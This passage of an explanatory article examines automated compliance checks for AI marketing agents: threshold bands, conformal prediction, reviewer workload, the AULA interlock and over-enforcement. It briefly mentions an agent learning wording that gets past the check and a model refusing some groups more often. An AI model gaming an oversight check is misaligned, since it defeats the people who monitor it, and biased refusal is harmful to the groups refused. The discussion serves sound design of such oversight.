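Sending some pairs to people did not reduce the errors. Without extra weight, the single cut-off makes about 90 mistakes in 10,000 pairs. The three bands make about 113 mistakes on the 9,860 pairs they decide, even though people take the other 140. Atri acknowledges that the bands do not yet beat a single cut-off but argues that they still help by collecting the uncertain cases in one place. However, the figures suggest that people mostly reviewed the wrong cases.

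The heavily weighted version made no errors among its automatic decisions in validation, but 3.18% of them were wrong in testing, well over the limit. Cut-offs that meet an error limit on the data used to choose them may not meet it on new data, so a company has to check them on labelled actions that weren't used in the tuning.

The design also treats relevance as compliance. A low score can mean that a clause has nothing to do with the rule. In the shop example, a delivery notice would score low against the ban in Article 13(1) and fall in the non-compliant band, although the ban doesn't cover it. An unlawful discount email would score high and fall in the compliant band.

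The paper also describes positives inconsistently, in some places as clauses that give sufficient evidence of compliance and in others as risky clauses, so it is unclear whether the 97.5% is a rate of finding good clauses or bad ones. It calls its probabilities calibrated without reporting a calibration error.

Atri also wrongly presents ACORD, the dataset used to train the encoder to rank clauses, as a benchmark of insurance clauses and the rules they should satisfy. According to *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), the dataset contains clauses from commercial contracts, rated from one to five stars for how well they match a lawyer's search for a model to copy. One example query of the 114 is about insurance. A five-star rating means that a clause is a good starting point for drafting, not that it complies with a law.

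Wang and colleagues also report that plain keyword search scored 52.5% on a measure of how well the top five results are ranked. Atri's encoder scored 38% to 42%, so it seems to have ranked clauses worse than keyword search, which needs no training.

The encoder gives the same score to the same text every time, so an auditor can repeat a decision. Using two cut-offs is reasonable, provided the company applies them to a calibrated probability of violation.

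### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to decide which cases to send to a person. It produces a set of possible labels for each action, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one.

1. The company takes n labelled actions that the model did not see in training. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high result means that the model was badly wrong.
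2. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate it accepts, and q is the result at that position.
3. For a new action, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 labelled emails and α = 10%, q is the 90th result. Suppose it is 0.70, so the program keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.30. For one email, the model gives Article 13(1) the label "conflicting" with a probability of 0.85. Only that label remains, so the program blocks the email. For another email, the model gives "does not apply" a probability of 0.50, "partial" 0.40 and "conflicting" 0.10. The first two labels remain, so a person decides.

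The guarantee requires the new email and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source in no special order. The new email's result is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. In Saka's tests on human rights cases, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer 91% to 92% of the time.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

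A 90% guarantee applies to all emails together, so more than 10% of the automatic decisions can be wrong. Suppose half of the emails get a set with every label, which can't be wrong. All the errors then fall on the other half, and if the program decides those emails itself, up to 20% of its decisions could be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws this distinction and tries to control the error rate among the answers a system gives.

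The guarantee also holds only on average over all emails. If 1 in 100 is unlawful, the sets could omit "conflicting" for every unlawful email and still reach 90%. Saka calculates a separate q for each correct answer to prevent this. To keep "conflicting" in the set for 99% of unlawful emails, the shop would need at least 99 labelled violations. With fewer, the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list, and the program has to keep "conflicting" for every email.

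Conformal prediction can't make a weak model useful. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that average coverage holds regardless of the model's quality, but the prediction sets can become uninformative. A poor judge model would produce sets with several labels for most emails, so nearly everything would go to a person.

On the full set of 1,000 cases, Saka's final system, which controls errors separately for each answer, was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided alone and sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person. The errors it let through made up 0.5% of all cases. Together with the 96.8% accuracy, this implies that it decided only about one case in six, so people would have to review the rest. Always answering "violation" would have been right 89.8% of the time.

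#### When the guarantee fails

New emails may differ from the labelled ones because the shop starts a new kind of campaign, the law changes, or the agent learns which wording gets past the check. Any of these can break the guarantee without visible signs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the problem by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new ones. It warns that the sets may grow when the difference is severe, and that larger sets do not show that the model has become reliable.

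The guarantee can fail even when the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a language model saw other agents all give the same wrong answer before it gave its own. Coverage could also fall if a judge model reads the mailing agent's opinion that an email is lawful. The shop should keep such opinions out of the description or include them in the calibration examples.

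The method also assumes that each example has one correct label, which is a problem when the law is disputed. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that coverage may fall short when people disagree about the label, and describes a variant that calibrates on several possible labels for each example. A test set that keeps every lawyer's answer would make it possible to use this variant.

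### What reviewers can handle

Holding an email helps only if somebody has time to review it. In the invented table of 1,000 emails used earlier to count mistakes, the check labelled 212 "partial". At the same rate, a campaign of 10,000 birthday emails would produce 2,120 reviews, which would take 106 hours at three minutes each.

Many of these reviews would involve the same question. If 1,500 customers bought through the same old checkout page, a reviewer can check that page once and settle the element for all of them. So the program should group held emails by their open element, as it does for unsettled legal meanings.

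Reviewers can also rely too much on the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, which identifies three ways that heavy review workloads erode scrutiny: automation bias (a tendency to accept what a machine suggests), decision fatigue and disengagement. Eventually, reviewers approve cases by reflex. The paper also cites Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight is hardest to scale where a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. Marketing emails are an example, because an agent can write one in seconds but checking it may require an old record.

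Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably solve this. Saka cites two studies of people who received sets of possible answers. Hullman and colleagues caution that such sets don't automatically improve decisions, while Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. The benefit may therefore depend on how informative the sets are and how reviewers use them.

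Review is much less useful when reviewers make mistakes. The earlier calculation assumed a perfect reviewer and recommended review for any email with a 1% to 75% chance of being unlawful. If the reviewer instead misses one violation in five but never blocks a lawful email, the range shrinks to between 1.3% and 13%, and above 13% it is better to block the email outright. Saka's 96.3% also needs correcting for reviewer mistakes, since it counts every error sent to a person, whether or not the person would notice it. If reviewers corrected 80% of those errors, the figure would fall to 77%.

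The shop can measure its reviewers' error rate by adding emails with known answers to the queue, including some clear violations. It can also ask reviewers to decide the open element before they see the model's suggested label. If the queue grows too long, the remaining emails should stay on hold, because releasing them automatically would let conflicts through unreviewed. Atri adds that companies should audit which groups of people or business units the program sends to review disproportionately often.

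### Coded rules with a second opinion

A program can escalate a case to a person when two different kinds of check disagree, instead of relying on one probability. Blycha and colleagues proposed such a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November 2026. It registers every AI agent to a responsible person or company and attaches legal documents that define what the agent may do. Before each action, a program called the legal interlock applies these documents and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a person, or forward to a central system that has more information.

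A document can pair an ordinary legal clause with a coded one, and the code doesn't have to capture the full meaning of the legal text. In one example, the legal clause requires an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code requires it to call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. This avoids having to translate a vague standard into exact rules, but an agent can obey the code and still act badly.

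The parties can therefore add a semantic evaluator, which may be a model, a person or both, to compare the proposed action with the ordinary legal clause. If the code would allow the action but the evaluator finds it inconsistent with the clause, the interlock can escalate it. For the birthday email, code could confirm that there is an unsubscribe link, and the evaluator would assess whether the link is clear.

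Pairing the code with the evaluator should catch more violations, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose the code misses 10% of violations and the evaluator misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same violation 2% of the time. If the code wrongly stops 1% of lawful emails and the evaluator 5%, together they stop about 6%. The benefit shrinks if both depend on the same incomplete description, because a missing fact can cause both to err.

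AULA also prevents the agent from suppressing an escalation, and once a person approves an action, the interlock carries out only that action. If there are too many escalations, the system can narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. It records the name of the person who gave each approval, which makes careless approvals traceable but doesn't prevent them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture doesn't control the quality of a reviewer's judgement.

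No empirical evidence yet shows that AULA works. Its developers are running simulations on a supercomputer but have published no quantitative results, and they describe their statements about preventing particular failures as design claims. The closest evidence they cite is a study of the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around a language model that advises on public-sector questions. The harness improved all four models tested, across about 12,600 responses, but the study covered single answers to questions and excluded agents that act.

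### Does automatic compliance over-enforce the law?

Even an accurate check could apply the law more strictly than people want. Officials overlook minor breaches of many rules, and people expect them to, which is why participants at the Cambridge workshop worried about perfect enforcement. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues also cite legal scholars who argue that perfect enforcement impedes the development of the law.

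False alarms and strict readings of vague wording add to the problem because they stop lawful conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how it should treat rules that divide benefits between consumers and companies. A human compliance team faces the same choices but can make exceptions, whereas a program applies one choice to every customer. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to refuse requests from one group of people more often than from another, which could break discrimination law.

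Their main reply is that agents probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly. The cost rule leaves room for this only when it is uncertain whether an email is unlawful, because it allows an email if the chance of a violation is small. When an email clearly breaks a rule, p is 1 and the program blocks it whatever the costs, even if the rule is rarely enforced. A shop has little ground for complaint, because it had a duty to obey the rule before it used an agent. If the rule is too strict, it is better for legislators to change it.

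*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes that legislators write some AI regulations to take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Its sample clause, for a law on exporting AI models, requires a tool that has false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and produces a readable summary for human review. The percentages are illustrative. If 1 in 100 of a shop's emails were unlawful, half the alarms from a tool that just met both limits would be false.

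O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies that properly use an approved tool could get fewer inspections, or a presumption that they complied. This would reduce over-blocking because a missed violation would cost the company less. If M fell from €96 to €36, the shop's threshold would rise from 4% to 10%, and it would block fewer lawful emails. It would also send more unlawful ones, harming their recipients. This protection should therefore depend on how many violations the tool catches, and O'Keefe and Frazier would deny it to companies that give the tool misleading information.

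They also imagine regulators running AI systems that answer companies' questions almost instantly. A shop unsure whether cheese counts as similar to wine could ask the regulator's system before blocking the email. That would avoid some needless caution, but a mistake in the regulator's system could spread to every company that relied on it.
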